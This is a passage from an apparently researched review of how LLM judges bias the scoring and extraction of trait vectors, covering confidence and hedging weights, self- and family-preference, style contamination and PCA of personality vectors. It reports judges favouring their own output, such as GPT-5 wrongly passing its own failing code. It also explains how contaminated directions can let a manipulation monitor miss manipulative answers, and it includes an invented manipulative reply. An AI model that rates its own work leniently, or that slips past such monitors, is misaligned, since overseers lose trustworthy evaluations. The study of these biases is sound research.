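In ordinary answers, a confident tone comes with many other qualities, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was better. In separate calls, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including confidence, hedging and calibration. For each judge, they then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's overall choice from its 87 comparisons and gives each attribute a weight.

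The table shows the average size of these weights, ignoring sign, on a scale where 1 is the average attribute. The last column shows how often pairs of judges who preferred different responses overall still agreed about which response had more of the attribute. Guessing would give 50%.

| Attribute | Rank of 87 | Weight | Agreement despite different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 1 | 5.37 | 92% |
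| Final-answer correctness | 2 | 3.94 | 66% |
| Strategy quality | 3 | 2.96 | 68% |
| Calibration | 7 | 1.94 | 62% |
| Acknowledgement of limitations | 23 | 1.04 | 93% |
| Confidence | 35 | 0.83 | 84% |
| Assertiveness | 62 | 0.64 | 85% |
| Hedging | 70 | 0.57 | 89% |

Confidence, assertiveness and hedging all have below-average weights, while calibration has nearly twice the average. Taken at face value, this is good news, because it suggests that judges give more weight to whether confidence is justified than to how confident an answer sounds.

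The regression weights need cautious interpretation for two reasons. First, confidence, assertiveness, forcefulness and directness overlap, so the regression may spread one strong preference across several small weights. Second, judges that chose different winners mostly agreed about which response hedged more but often disagreed about which was better calibrated. A judge may rate an answer as well calibrated partly because it already favours that answer or because of the answer's tone. In either case, some of the effect of tone would appear under calibration.

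Confidence and quality also appear to be correlated in ordinary responses. For the typical judge, the response it rated more confident was preferred by people or benchmarks 65% of the time, compared with 54% for the response it rated more hedged. In the earlier model's terms, ρ is probably not zero for confidence, so a direction built from ordinary chat answers could contain a confident tone even if tone did not influence the judge.

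Neither EMBER nor the studies by Yin and colleagues and Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, the usual judge for trait vectors. Their judges also assessed which answer was correct or better, and those judgements may not predict how tone affects a trait score.

### Why the sign may depend on the label

A hedge can lower an answer's score under one label and raise it under another. "I am not sure" seems a weakness when the judge is scoring correctness. The human scoring schemes for wisdom give credit for recognising uncertainty, so a judge using a similar rubric may reward the same phrase. A judge scoring manipulation may read "you definitely need to do this" as pressure and "you might want to consider this" as respect for the user's choice. Kharchenko and colleagues note a similar split among people, who value hedging in scientific writing but often hear it as uncertainty in a job interview.

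| Label | Likely effect of a hedge on the score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Lower | Measured for most judges in EMBER |
| Competent | Lower | Measured in simulated job interviews |
| Wise | Higher | Conjecture from human scoring schemes |
| Manipulative | Lower | Conjecture |

The prediction for wisdom is the least certain. If hedges make a speaker seem less competent, and a judge expects a wise person to be competent, hedging could lower the wisdom score too. The effect may depend on the rubric. Hedging should raise the score if the rubric lists "recognises the limits of knowledge", but if the rubric mentions only good judgement, the score depends on the judge's general impression.

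No published study appears to vary hedging in the same responses while asking a judge about different traits. The experiment would be fairly cheap:

1. Collect 200 short responses to requests for advice, including good and bad advice, and honest and manipulative answers. Half of the questions should have a known answer and half an uncertain one, since only the second kind justifies a hedge.
2. Write three versions of each response: one with no markers, one with two hedges and one with two markers of certainty. Keep the length the same, and have people confirm that the advice hasn't changed.
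3. Count the markers automatically. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides suitable word lists, with "perhaps" and "might" among the hedges and "clearly" and "definitely" among the markers of certainty. Its matching rule ignores a marker if a negation such as "not" appears in the three words before it.
4. Have one judge score every version from 0 to 100 for correctness, wisdom and manipulation, in separate calls, with prompts that differ only in the trait and its definition.
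5. For each label, average the change in score between the plain version and the other two. Have informed people score a sample of the responses as well, to separate bias from justified changes.

If the changes in score have a standard deviation of about 15 points across responses, 200 responses would give each average a standard error of about 1 point, which is small enough to detect an effect of 3 points. Under the hypothesis, hedges should raise wisdom scores and lower the other two. If they lower all three, the judge may be lowering scores for hedges whatever the label, and that bias would push a wisdom vector towards assertive prose.

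### What a direction would pick up

Hedging can contaminate a direction only if the target model's activations represent hedging, and there is good evidence that they do. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats the uncertainty in a model's wording as a single direction in its activations. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that boosting 20 internal features linked to uncertainty made Qwen3-4B's answers sound less certain. A stronger boost produced more doubt when statements were improbable, but the effect was small and didn't grow when they were probable. A difference of means can therefore pick up hedging, although its effect varies with the content.

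The contrast prompts may also add some of the confident tone, independently of the judge. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than language models did, and the models used many more emphatic words. If an instruction to manipulate makes the target model write in a similar persuasive style, the manipulative responses will sound more certain than the honest ones before the judge scores them.

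Style weights of opposite sign for hedging would make the wisdom and manipulation vectors look more opposed than they should, as a bias towards polish would. In the earlier model, suppose that wisdom, manipulation and hedging are perpendicular directions of equal length, so the two traits are unrelated. Suppose also that the judge alone sorts the responses, that hedging is unrelated to both traits in them, and that its style weight is +0.5 for wisdom and −0.5 for manipulation. The extracted vectors then have a cosine of −0.2. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that wisdom and manipulation are opposites.

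The clearest cases are responses where tone and trait point in different directions. Suppose someone asks whether to lend a brother their emergency savings to open a restaurant. These two invented answers are both 35 words long:

- **Blunt and wise:** "Don't lend him your emergency savings. If the restaurant fails, you lose your safety net, and the debt will sit between you for years. Give him a smaller sum that you can afford to lose."
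- **Hedged and unwise:** "There may be several sides to this, and much could depend on your circumstances. Family is perhaps worth more than money, so it might be reasonable to lend him the savings and see what happens."

The first answer considers what happens if the plan fails and offers a way to help without that risk. The second sounds balanced but recommends the gamble. The first would have a clearly higher projection on an uncontaminated wisdom direction. On a direction contaminated by hedging, with a style-to-trait ratio of 0.5, the two would score equally if the first were two standard deviations wiser and the second four standard deviations more hedged. If the gap in hedging were any larger, the unwise answer would score higher.

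For manipulation, suppose someone asks whether to cancel a gym membership that cost £240 last year. They went twice, they can rejoin at the same price, and nobody has any figures on how people feel after leaving. Again, both answers have 35 words:

- **Assertive and honest:** "Cancel the gym membership. You only went twice last year, so each visit cost you £120. You definitely don't need it to stay fit, and you can rejoin at the same price whenever you like."
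- **Soft and manipulative:** "You might be right to cancel, though perhaps you went more often than you remember. Most people who leave seem to regret it, and it could be hard on the friends who believed in you."

The second answer makes the user doubt an accurate memory, invents a majority and appeals to guilt, all in gentle language. It would have a high projection on an uncontaminated manipulation direction, and the first answer would have a low one. A direction that partly encodes assertiveness would bring the two projections closer together or reverse their order. A monitor based on it could flag the honest answer and miss the manipulative one. Steering away from it could turn "Cancel the gym membership" into "You might want to think about cancelling" while leaving the appeal to guilt in place.

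## Text that resembles the judge's own

A judge has self-preference if it scores its own text above other text of equal quality. It has family preference if it does the same for text from related models, as when a large Llama model favours text from a small one. Unlike word count or the number of hedges, resemblance to the judge's own writing depends on both the response and the judge, so the same response can gain points for it from one judge and none from another.

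The hard part of measuring either bias is establishing that the texts being compared are of equal quality. A judge that prefers its own code to another model's may simply write better code. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the strong models' preference for themselves was deserved. Harmful self-preference occurred mostly on questions where the judge itself did badly. For tasks without an answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) uses verdicts from other sources as a proxy for quality.

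Even an answer key isn't enough to isolate self-preference, because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and if it guesses, it will often pick its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one and counting only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance of being the better one, and 22.9 points of that remained after the correction. On a reading test, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33.5% to −7.6 points, so it slightly favoured other models' mistakes over its own. About half of the earlier findings that they rechecked lost statistical significance.

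### The same answer, different judges

Another way to separate bias from quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures family preference only.

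A common statistic subtracts a judge's average support for other families' answers from its support for its own family's answers. Support is the share of comparisons won, with a tie counting as half. This statistic correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers, so it mostly measured ability. The corrected statistic compares the support a family's answers received from their own family's judge with the support they received from the other three judges.

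| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Common statistic (points) | Corrected lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +6 | +3.4 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +16 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +6 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0 | +7.6 |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift, although Qwen appears very biased and Yi appears fair by the common statistic. Yi's judge gave about half of its support to Yi's answers, which seems neutral on its own, but the other judges gave those answers much less support.

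The lift barely changed when Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality, length and general similarity of style, or when they added human verdicts for the pairs on which two annotators agreed. But in 55% of pairs, reversing the order of the answers changed the judge's choice of winner. Those pairs count as ties, which dilutes any real preference.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

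Comparing judges on the same answer controls for that answer's quality, but not for a standard of quality that a model uses both to write and to judge. If training leads a model to favour a certain kind of answer, it will both write such answers and reward them. This is a bias only if the standard is wrong, and Ansari and colleagues have not finished the physician review that could settle that.

Ranks also don't translate into points on a judge filter's scale. When the same judges scored answers from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash rated its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own 0.75 points lower. Some of each gap comes from how lenient or strict the judge is in general, which doesn't affect ranks.

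### One response at a time

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests judges in a setup closer to how a judge filter works. Twelve judges marked responses against yes-or-no criteria, usually one response and one criterion at a time. Among criteria that a response really failed, the paper measures bias as the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own responses, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

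GPT-5 on code was the most extreme case. It wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of about 20. Most other judges had ratios between 1 and 2 on code. On simple instructions such as "use no commas", nearly every ratio was above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On medical chat, where a majority vote of five judges served as a proxy for ground truth, GPT-5 raised its own score by almost 5 points out of 100, while both Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with others'.

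Self-preference was much weaker when judges scored responses one at a time than when they chose between two. The judge filter used for trait vectors also scores responses one at a time, so self-preference should affect it less.

Pombal and colleagues then recalculated the ratio within groups of responses of similar length or predictability. Predictability is how probable the words of a response are, on average, according to the judge model. They also asked each judge whether it had written the response.

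| Responses compared | Simple instructions | Medical chat | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Most predictable quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Judge recognises its own text | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Judge doesn't recognise its own text | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Self-preference persisted in some of these groups but disappeared among the shortest medical answers and programs, and among the most predictable responses to simple instructions. The less predictable groups contain too few of the judges' own responses to be informative. The 5.32 and the 1.88 aren't directly comparable, because the length rows cover all twelve judges, including GPT-5, while the other rows cover only the nine open models.

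### Studies that found little or no preference

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, replaced prose with lists of story ingredients. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. Their choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them.

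Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to almost zero when they excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The average effect was also not significant when they kept all ten judges but allowed each its own bias. But the biases varied a lot between judges, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased.

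In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues attached a label to each selection. Labelling it "your own selection" rather than another language model's raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made it. The real source made no difference to the score, but this is weak evidence against self-preference because they had paired selections that the judge had already scored almost equally without labels.

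In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) report a more direct null result, from health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They tested whether judges favoured answers from their own model family, after allowing for human ratings and the other judges' scores. The effect was at most 0.035 standard deviations and could easily be chance. Only two families both wrote answers and served as judges, and the judges barely agreed with people or with one another on this material. Even so, the result shows that family preference isn't universal.

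These results are reasonably consistent if judges mainly prefer a way of writing. The preference appears in English prose and in code, and disappears when there is no prose to recognise. The health-advice result fits less well, unless family resemblances are weaker in those languages, which nobody has tested.

### Familiarity, recognition and quality

The familiarity explanation is that judges reward text they find easy to predict. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token of text from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text. Adding this difference to the statistical model cut the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't establish that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, since good answers might be both easier to predict and more deserving of high scores. In the most predictable quarter of Pombal and colleagues' data, little or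 no self-preference remained for instructions and medical chat, which fits the familiarity explanation, but some remained for code.

A judge may also favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it preferred that text. The gap on code between 1.88 and 0.72 also supports this explanation. But a judge might say "I wrote this" because the program looks correct to it, in which case its good opinion leads it to claim the program. Recognition also can't explain the family lift, because no judge in the study that found it saw anything it had written.

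Labelling text with its author gives mixed evidence on recognition. Labels raised scores in the story-ingredient study, but naming the models slightly reduced self-preference among Ansari and colleagues' judges, by 0.09 places. This may be because judges in the first study were told that the work was their own, while Ansari and colleagues used names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", which a model may not recognise as its own. Judge filters for trait vectors don't normally name the author, so the effect of labels matters little here.

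The third explanation is that the judge responds to quality, or misjudges it. GPT-5's failures might be harder to spot than a weaker model's, which would raise its ratio without any self-preference. But on tests that both GPT-5 and a comparably strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program. Plausibly, the misunderstanding that caused the bug also keeps the judge from detecting it. The equivalent for wisdom would be a model that writes platitudes instead of good advice and also rates them as good advice.

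The three explanations are also hard to separate inside the judge. *Breaking the Mirror* reports vectors that suppressed self-preference in up to 97% of biased cases, but they also made the judge unstable when its preference for its own answer was legitimate.

Familiarity is the most worrying of the three for trait vectors, because it can favour any response that reads like the judge's own prose. Recognition and shared mistakes matter most when a model judges its own responses, which few groups allow.

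### When the preference cancels

Nobody appears to have measured self-preference in an extracted trait vector, so the numbers in the following cases are invented.

Suppose first that the judge adds 8 points to everything the target model writes. On wisdom alone, four responses from the "wise" instruction would score 60, 70, 80 and 90, and four from the "rash" instruction would score 10, 20, 30 and 40. A filter keeps wise responses that score above 70 and rash ones that score below 30. Without the bonus, it keeps the 80 and 90 and the 10 and 20, and the average scores of the two kept groups differ by 70 points. With the bonus, it also keeps the wise response at 70, which now scores 78, and the difference falls to 65.

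The vector is therefore about 7% shorter, but in the earlier linear model it points the same way, because the bonus is the same for every response and can't favour one style over another. The bonus only makes the filter more lenient on one side and stricter on the other, so self-preference does less damage here than in a leaderboard, where a bonus for one model directly changes which model wins.

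### When one pole sounds like the judge

The bonus no longer cancels out if it depends on a response's style. An instruction to be wise may produce the calm, even-handed prose that a chatbot writes by default, while an instruction to be rash moves the model away from that style. If the judge's default prose is similar, more of the text on the wise side will resemble the judge's own.

Suppose there are 12 wise responses and 12 rash ones. Eight of the wise responses and four of the rash ones are in assistant-like prose, and the rest are in plainer prose. Within each style, the scores for wisdom alone are spread evenly over 64, 72, 80 and 88 for the wise responses, and over 12, 20, 28 and 36 for the rash ones. The judge adds 10 points for assistant-like prose, and the cutoffs are again 70 and 30.

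| Stage | Assistant-like, wise side | Assistant-like, rash side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 8 of 12 (67%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 33 points |
| After an unbiased filter | 6 of 9 (67%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 33 points |
| After the biased filter | 8 of 11 (73%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 58 points |

The instructions alone create a 33-point gap in how much the two sides sound like an assistant, and this gap would remain even with a perfect judge. The biased judge widens it to 58 points, mostly by discarding rash responses that sound like an assistant. The difference in wisdom between the two sides only falls from 60 points to 58. Steering with this vector would make the target model sound wiser, but also more like a default chatbot.

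For "manipulative", the sign would probably reverse. The honest side is likely to be closer to an assistant's normal prose, so the manipulation vector would partly encode how far a text departs from that prose. An honest speaker with an unusual style, such as a gruff mechanic, could then score high on manipulation.

### When the groups mix authors

A researcher who labels existing chat answers may have text from several models. Suppose that models A and B each wrote 100 answers, 20 at each of five wisdom levels (30, 40, 50, 60 and 70). The judge belongs to A's family and adds 10 points to A's answers. Answers scoring 60 or more go into the wise group, and those scoring 40 or less go into the unwise group.

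The judge puts 60 of A's answers in the wise group and 20 in the unwise group, and 40 of B's in each. A therefore wrote 60% of the wise group but only a third of the unwise group, although the two models are equally wise. As a result, the difference of means includes 27% of the average difference between the target model's representations of A's text and B's. That difference could reflect vocabulary, formatting, or a habit of ending with a question.

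A uniform bonus for one model's text is enough to bias the vector here, because authorship differs between the groups. If one model had written all the text, the bonus would have cancelled out.

### When the target model judges itself

A uniform bonus also cancels when a target model judges its own responses. However, the style familiar to the judge is now exactly the target model's default style, so the gap between the poles could matter more. The judge may also share the target model's misunderstanding of the trait.

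Suppose the wise instruction produces 150 wise responses and 50 balanced platitudes, and an outside judge and the target model both accept all the wise ones. The outside judge wrongly accepts 10% of the platitudes, so they make up 5 of the 155 responses it keeps, or 3%. The target model wrongly accepts 40% of them, so they make up 20 of 170, or 12%. If the rash side contains no platitudes, the subtraction keeps this difference, and the vector points partly towards platitudes.

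Zeng and colleagues' use of gpt-oss-20b to judge its own text creates this risk, though it doesn't show that their vectors have the fault.

### Judges from another provider

All six groups in the first section's comparison of filters used a judge from a different company than their target model. This rules out strict self-preference and should make shared mistakes less likely. When several models wrote the answers in a pool, the judge needs to come from a different model family from all of them.

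Models from different companies can still write in similar styles. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging, but warns that the bias may persist because models learn from overlapping text. Pombal and colleagues add that many models are probably related through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Among Mukherjee and colleagues' judges, the three pairs with the most similar scores each included models from two different companies.

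Using an outside judge also does not reduce the gap between the poles. The example with 12 responses on each side requires only that the judge favour the prose that the wise instruction tends to produce, which it can do even if it comes from a different family than the target model. GPT-4.1-mini was not among the judges in the family-preference, rubric or medical studies, so the size of its bonus for familiar prose is unknown.

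## What existing trait vectors reveal about style

Another way to look for these biases is to check finished trait vectors for style. Finding style in a vector doesn't show that it came from the judge, because contrast prompts also change how the target model writes. Several groups' vectors show signs of style, but only one published experiment seems to have changed the judge and compared the resulting vectors.

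### Trait vectors compared with human ratings

Geng and colleagues provide the best starting point because they compared their vectors with human ratings. The ratings come from an online quiz in which volunteers place fictional characters on scales between opposite traits, such as cowardly and brave. The version of the dataset they used contains 77 million ratings from 3.4 million participants.

A character's rating and a list of 3,584 activations have no common scale, so the researchers compared relationships between traits instead:

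1. For each pair of trait scales, they correlated the human ratings across characters. The correlation is high if, for example, the characters people consider kind are also the ones they consider forgiving.
2. For the same pair, they correlated the two trait vectors from Qwen 2.5-7B.
3. They then correlated the two sets of results, over 73,920 pairs of scales.

The match for all 385 scales was 0.765, and none of 10,000 shuffles of the trait names came close to this figure. Leaving out pairs that people treat as near-synonyms lowered the match only to 0.708. The vectors capture much of what people mean by trait words.

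Part of the match may come from the characters named in the prompts. To extract a vector for cunning, the researchers had the model play the five characters that people rated most cunning and the five they rated least cunning. Cunning characters tend to share other traits, which the human ratings also record, so the choice of characters could have introduced some of the human pattern into the vectors. On the same 220 traits, the match was 0.775 when prompts named both a character and a trait, and 0.635 when they named only the trait. Some of this drop may be noise, since the trait-only prompts produced fewer usable responses.

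GPT-4.1-mini filtered the model's responses but had no part in the human ratings, so it can't have created the pattern in those ratings. But a match with human ratings is a poor test for style contamination, because contamination can improve the match. Suppose people's ratings for "knowledgeable" and "big vocabulary" correlate at 0.6, but the target model represents the two qualities as perpendicular directions, so uncontaminated vectors would have a similarity of 0. If a judge favoured long words and left a style-to-trait ratio of 0.5 in the knowledge vector, the similarity would rise to 0.45, closer to the human figure.

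The earlier test of stricter cutoffs doesn't help either. It reused responses that had passed the first filter, and a stricter cutoff doesn't necessarily change a biased vector's angle.

In the human check, the filter kept 37% of the responses in which people did not see the intended pole. If those responses were longer or more polished than the ones it rejected, that would be direct evidence that style influenced the selection. Geng and colleagues have released their materials, so someone could test this.

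### Competence or register

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In the 385 trait vectors, the first component explains 37% of the variation and the second 22%. The second is clearly social warmth, since it separates kind from cruel and friendly from unfriendly. The first separates opposites such as knowledgeable and ignorant, diligent and lazy, factual and exaggerating, vague and precise, and small vocabulary and big vocabulary.

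Geng and colleagues interpret the first component as intellectual competence, one of two dimensions that psychologists found in 1968 in people's impressions of personality. When they removed the component from every vector, the match with human ratings fell from 0.765 to 0.614, which is good support for this interpretation. Removing an artefact with no counterpart in human judgement should have left the match unchanged or improved it.

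The component could also be a dimension of register, meaning how formal, technical and careful the language is. Vocabulary and precision are partly properties of wording. The instructions for writing the scenarios also ruled out situations in which one response would imply greater competence. If the scenarios followed this rule, the decisions in the two sets of responses should have differed little in competence, so the difference may lie more in how the model expressed them. This argument is weaker for scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, where a difference in competence is unavoidable.

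Principal component analysis also gives more weight to longer vectors, and the researchers seem to have left the vectors at their original lengths. If register shifts Qwen's activations a lot, it could dominate the first component even if most traits depend on it only slightly.

In one of their checks, the average of all 385 vectors was only 6.8% as long as a typical vector, so the vectors don't all point the same way. They could still share a register direction, because the order of the poles is arbitrary. A vector that runs from ignorant to knowledgeable would contain formal register with a positive sign, and one that runs from deep to shallow would contain it with a negative sign. These register components would cancel in the average.

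The human ratings can't show whether the component reflects competence or register, because people may mix the two as well. A viewer may rate a character as knowledgeable because the character uses long words. The component is probably a mixture of both, and separating them would take text in which one appears without the other, such as lines from an expert who speaks plainly or a fool who uses jargon.

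### Characters who sound unlike themselves

Geng and colleagues collected quoted lines from 256 fictional characters they had not used in the prompts, at least 300 words for each. They measured how closely the activations for these lines matched each trait vector, and compared the resulting profile with people's ratings of the character. The median correlation was 0.33 over all 385 traits, and 0.40 over the 195 traits that had matched human ratings best. For Michael Corleone in *The Godfather*, the correlation was 0.77 on those 195 traits.

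About 5–7% of characters had negative correlations, depending on the set of traits. These are the examples that the researchers describe:

| Character | How people rate him | How his lines projected |
|---|---|---|
| Denny Crane | An absent-minded lawyer in decline | Focused and precise |
| Aladdin | A spontaneous goof-off | Studious and disciplined |
| Little John | A warm companion | Cold and self-interested |

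The researchers conclude that the vectors capture the persona a character's words convey, which can differ from the character's deeper disposition. Crane's case also fits an explanation based on register, because his confident speech seems to have counted as precision.

However, the people who rated Crane knew how he behaves, while the model had only his lines. Someone who had read only those lines might also have called him focused and precise. Nobody in the study rated the lines alone, so the study can't show whether the vectors give tone more weight than a human reader would. It also can't show where the weight on tone came from. The filter, the role-play prompts and the target model's own associations could all have contributed.

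Anyone using such a vector as a monitor may care less about the source of the weakness than about its effect. A wisdom vector with the same weakness would give high readings to a confident speaker with poor judgement.

### Signs of style in other vectors

Lu and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on their 240 trait vectors. In two of their models, four dimensions were enough to explain 70% of the variation, and Llama 3.3 70B needed seven. These are the traits closest to each end of Llama's three leading dimensions:

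| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| First | Diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic, earnest | Flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter |
| Second | Reserved, dispassionate, detached, rationalist, grounded | Rhetorical, dramatic, metaphorical, poetic, artistic |
| Third | Casual, chill, accessible, empathetic, forgiving | Technical, bombastic, specialised, ritualistic, erudite |

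The second dimension looks very stylistic, but this isn't evidence of contamination. The trait list includes many words for ways of speaking, and accurate vectors for "poetic" and "metaphorical" should point in similar directions.

The third dimension is more suspicious because it groups warmth with plain language. "Forgiving" and "casual" are at the same end, though a forgiving person need not be casual. In Qwen 3 32B, "callous" and "erudite" are at the opposite end. The contrast prompts could easily cause this grouping if an instruction to be forgiving also makes the model write more casually. The judge could strengthen it by giving casual answers higher forgiveness scores, but the analysis can't show whether it did.

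The first dimension runs from traits people expect of an AI assistant to traits its developers would discourage. If a judge favours assistant-like prose, as the research on self-preference suggests, vectors for praised traits would shift towards the assistant end. Similar dimensions appeared in all three target models, but the same judge scored all their responses, so the judge could explain part of the similarity.

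*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) examined which attention heads produce trait vectors. Attention heads are components that let a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In Qwen 2.5-7B, the same three heads in layer 20 contributed most to the vectors for all six traits tested: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and chronic helplessness. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar set of three in layer 14. The researchers call these "style modulation heads".

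To test what the heads do, they told Qwen to show a trait and set the output of its high-contribution heads to zero, starting with the three in layer 20 and then adding heads from layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge stayed stable. Disabling random heads had no such effect. Steering only the main heads also damaged the text less than steering the whole residual stream. For humour in Qwen, the highest average trait score that kept coherence at 80 or above was 60.7 when steering the heads and 17.8 when steering the residual stream.

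This result is roughly what we would expect if traits were entirely a matter of style, but the evidence doesn't fully justify the name. The experiments separate trait expression from factual knowledge but don't separate a trait from its style. Malicious advice, for example, depends on what it recommends as well as its tone. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses are more than stylistic artefacts, because steering the heads towards harmful traits sometimes hurt general abilities more than the usual method did. Traits that use the same heads also need not share a direction, since each head can write to the residual stream in 128 independent directions.

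The finding is still relevant to the personality vectors because Geng and colleagues used the same model and layer. Their vectors probably include a large contribution from these three heads. No published study seems to have tested whether that contribution accounts for the component that combines vocabulary with knowledge.

Steering experiments provide further evidence that models have usable directions for register. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested many stylistic traits on two models. Formal tone, informal tone and bullet points were among the ten most effective vectors for both models. Styles such as rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least effective for both. Zeng and colleagues found that several personality traits were easy to steer in Qwen3-8B but hard to steer in gpt-oss-20b, while hyperbole and sarcasm were steerable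 in both.

A vector can therefore pass a steering test partly through its effect on register. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) controlled for one version of this problem by testing whether a vector meant to make Gemma 2 9B use analogies merely simplified the text. Steered answers to creative-writing prompts contained more analogies and stayed fluent, which argues against simplification. They also grew from 49 tokens to 57, so the vector affected length, although an analogy takes some extra words.

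### One trait in three formats

If a trait vector contained only the trait, it should be nearly the same whichever kind of text it came from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this for "evil" in OLMo-3-7B, using short conversations and stories as well as their usual descriptions of a character called Alex. They computed a separate difference of means for each format from its own evil and harmless responses.

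The cosine between any two of the three vectors was below 0.5. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part shared by all three and a part specific to its format, with all the parts perpendicular. If the parts were equally long, the cosine would be exactly 0.5, so a lower value means the shared part accounts for less than half of each vector's squared length.

All three vectors nevertheless made the model more evil in every format, by an average of 10 to 13 points out of 100. In conversations, the vector from stories had a larger effect (25.5 points) than the vector from conversations (18.8). Quite different vectors steered well, as with Braun's seven types of prompt.

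The format-specific parts reflect how evil differs from harmlessness within each format, including differences in content, and not simply the style of a story or a conversation. Both sides of each subtraction had the same format, so anything common to stories would have cancelled out. Steering with the conversation vector produced more evil justified by moral ideals and very little sadism, while steering with the description vector produced more attacks by people whose pride had been hurt. The formats also used different examples and scenarios.

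Sampling noise may also have lowered the cosines. Only 14% of the pairs from conversations and 28% of those from stories passed the filter, compared with 72% from descriptions, so the conversation and story vectors were probably computed from few responses.

The character that a model plays can have a similar effect. Geng and colleagues computed separate vectors for the same trait from different pairs of characters, such as a cunning one and a guileless one. These vectors had a median similarity of 0.595, although each came from at most 30 responses per character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also found that vectors for the same trait differed consistently when the model adopted different personas, and that these differences affected steering and probe accuracy.

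These comparisons show that a trait vector depends heavily on the text it came from. They don't measure the judge's influence, because the differences could arise even if every response passed the filter.

### How expressive style changes personality scores

A judge can put style into a vector only if its scores depend on style. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, measured this dependence for the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits. They had GPT-5.2 hold 1,080 conversations in English and 1,080 in Japanese. The instructions varied whether the model should have a high level of a particular trait, whether it was chatting, selling or shopping, and whether it should express itself emotionally, rationally or in no specified way. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the personality GPT-5.2 showed on a five-point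 scale.

The table shows estimates of how much of the variation in English scores is due to the trait instruction and how much is due to the style instruction. The last column gives the correlation with scores from a second judge, o3-mini.

| Trait | Trait instruction | Style instruction | Correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 68% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Openness | 31% | 4% | 0.76 |
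| Extraversion | 21% | 27% | 0.82 |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 41% | 0.77 |

For conscientiousness, the style instruction accounted for about six times as much of the variation as the instruction to be conscientious did. In ordinary chat with no trait instruction, a rational style raised conscientiousness scores and lowered extraversion scores. An emotional style raised agreeableness and lowered conscientiousness.

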